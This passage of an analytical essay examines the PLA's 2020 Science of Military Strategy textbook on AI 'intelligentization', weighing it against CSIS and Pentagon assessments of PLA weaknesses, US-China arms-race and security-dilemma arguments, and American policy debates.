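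Some passages may also be meant for foreign readers, since any threat in the deterrence chapter works only if the other side hears it. The PLA's research academy had published an English version of its own 2001 edition, so Xiao's team surely knew that Americans would read theirs. But this is easy to overstate, because the US Air Force, rather than the PLA, translated the 2020 edition, and authors who wanted to frighten Washington would hardly have admitted that China was behind in AI. That admission may have had a domestic purpose, since being behind the United States is a good argument for a larger research budget.

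Foreign analysts also do not know how the book affected the officers who studied it. They cannot tell how closely officers read it, how far instructors departed from it, or whether a graduate would remember the passage on page 184 during a crisis. Xi has purged many senior officers since 2020, so the people who studied the book then may not be the ones who would command in a war.

Morris accepts that reasonable analysts can reach different conclusions from such partial sources, but warns that less capable ones will "mirror-image", or assume that the PLA thinks as their own side does. This mistake is easy to make with intelligentization. An American who reads about networks that join every sensor to every weapon will recognize the Pentagon's own plans and may assume that the PLA has similar programmes at a similar stage.

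### From the textbook to the force

Evidence about the PLA itself casts doubt on whether it could soon fight as the book describes. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed naval, air force and army operators and officials from countries including the United States, India, Japan and Taiwan for *Peace Disease*, a November report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Many of the interviewees had dealt with the PLA directly at sea, in the air or on land.

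Jones and colleagues report several weaknesses that bear on the textbook. They expect that the PLA would struggle in a major war even with ordinary joint operations, the stage before the multi-domain operations covered in chapter 13.

They also think the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means finding and hitting targets that planners did not pick in advance. The theory of control in chapter 10 works best against a fixed target such as an air base. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, fires and hides again is a much harder target, and AI ought to help most in such cases.

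Another problem is that a PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues see a risk of confusion and delay if the two disagree in battle. Better software would not remove that risk, because the two might still need an hour to agree on a plan it produced in seconds.

Corruption could undermine AI in a less obvious way, by giving it false data. The report mentions falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. A program that uses those records to decide which aircraft are fit to fly will approve unfit ones.

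Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, to balance studies that dwell on Chinese strengths, so their report is not an overall assessment. They acknowledge that China has improved in almost every area. They also cannot know how the PLA would perform in combat. Ma (2026) noted in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, a Fortune article about the report, that the PLA has not fought a major war since its conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago.

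The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power gives more weight to progress. Erickson (2025) quotes it at length in *Corruption, Cashiering, Continued Progress*. The Pentagon judged that the purges "very likely risk short term disruptions" but might eventually make the PLA more proficient. It also found that the PLA was making steady progress towards its 2027 goals, which include being able to fight and win a war over Taiwan.

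Its example of missile silos shows how both can be true. Corruption in procurement contributed to malfunctioning silo lids. The investigation probably led the rocket force to repair the lids, which would have made more missiles usable. But the Pentagon's personnel data stop in May 2025 at the latest, so they do not cover the investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general to fall.

Neither report shows how far the PLA has got with AI in particular. Wang and colleagues found many accounts of units using AI to manage supplies. They found only concepts and no published results for the faster decision cycle and for groups of machines that fight together, the uses that would do most to make a war "intelligentized".

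Their review ends in July 2025, and the PLA may have changed since then. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA has been applying lessons from the drone war in Ukraine to its training, procurement, hardware and force structure. This is better evidence of change than a textbook's references to intelligentization, because drones and training cost money. But cheap drones flown by human pilots are not yet the autonomous systems that PLA theorists have in mind.

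### Does the book describe an arms race?

In an arms race, each country arms largely because the other does. The textbook's AI section partly fits this pattern, since it describes the American third offset strategy and then sets out what China should do in response.

The book also gives a reason for developing military AI that is unrelated to the United States. If a social and technological revolution changes how all armies fight, as the section argues at the start, China would need military AI even if the Americans had none. The book therefore suggests that rivalry was one motive among others, but readers can't tell from it how large a part rivalry played.

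The hope of overtaking the United States makes an arms race more plausible. A latecomer can sometimes "leapfrog" a leader because it has less invested in the old way of doing things, as when some countries adopted mobile phones without laying many landlines. CSBA reported in 2021 that Chinese military theorists saw intelligentization as a rare chance for "leapfrog development", but cautioned that their writings were not authoritative. Wang and colleagues found the same hope in the newer literature, quoting a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology who wants AI to put the PLA a generation ahead of the armed forces of developed countries.

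Xiao's team was more restrained. Under their formula of foundation, lead and direction, the PLA works on all three stages of modernization, which is a slow and expensive way to overtake other militaries.

Chinese writers usually blame the race on Washington. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse the United States of extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its superiority. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons could start an arms race by making it easier for a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad.

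Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then seems to confirm the first's fears. An article in China-US Focus warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". It adds that both hope to gain from the technology, not merely defend the status quo. This makes the problem harder to solve, because reassurance can help when both states are afraid but does little when one wants to get ahead.

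### Citing the book as a reason to hurry

Few contributions to the recent debate about US-China competition in AI appear to use the textbook directly. Mayer's article is the clearest example of one that does. Wang and colleagues relied instead on newer articles for evidence of what PLA authors were thinking.

Mayer argues that the 2020 edition "validates" Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. Mayer urges the United States and its allies to harden their networks and "accelerate responsible AI adoption", and presents the book as support for Japan's defence plans and the technology programme that the United States shares with Britain and Australia. In 2021 CNA had already taken Chinese discussions of intelligent warfare as a sign that the US military should begin preparing for a PLA made more effective by AI.

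These documents form a loop. The third offset was partly a response to Chinese advances. *Science of Military Strategy* cited it when telling Chinese officers to pursue AI, and Mayer cited the book when calling for faster adoption in the United States. By the time Mayer wrote, the third offset hardly existed any more.

It would be wrong, though, to treat the textbook as a cause of American policy, because an administration that wanted military AI dominance had little need for page 176 of the book to justify seeking it. Peter Quaranto, a critic of the arms-race framing, quotes the strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".

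The best argument for Mayer's advice is that weapons take years to develop. If the United States waited until the PLA had working autonomous systems, it might be too late to respond, and a textbook can give early warning of how an army wants to develop. This is a fair reason to pay attention but a weaker reason to move quickly, because the book gives no timetable.

The lack of better measures makes overreaction more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite can photograph a bomber, but not the quality of the software that chooses its targets. Analysts therefore rely on what the other side writes, and military theorists tend to write about the force they would like to have. Even missile strength has been misjudged. In the late 1950s many American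 politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about them. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race would itself make war more likely, by speeding up the automation of weapons and leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They are mainly concerned about a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and do not think China is yet determined to pursue such a race. The 2020 textbook is poor evidence of whether it is, because its authors were thinking about drones, networks and command.

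The textbook's silence on human approval is not enough to support Mayer's warning that China faces fewer ethical limits and so could field immature systems sooner. Lim (2026) reports in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that PLA Daily has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but doubts that the PLA can keep that promise. Chinese military researchers also have practical reasons for caution, and Wang and colleagues found these researchers worried about hidden backdoors, faked signals and AI that makes things up. Fielding systems with these flaws early might give an enemy an advantage.

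Correcting an exaggerated view of the PLA does not necessarily lead countries to build weapons more slowly. Jones and colleagues catalogue the PLA's weaknesses, then recommend that the United States and its allies exploit them by speeding up production of cheap unmanned submarines. If governments treat both Chinese strength and Chinese weakness as reasons to accelerate, reading Chinese texts more accurately will not end the race by itself.

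Wang and colleagues suggest that what PLA authors write, and what they leave out, could also inform talks between Chinese and American officials or unofficial experts. They propose escalation and the loss of control over AI as possible subjects. The American side could begin by asking why Xiao's book calls for international rules on biology but not on AI.
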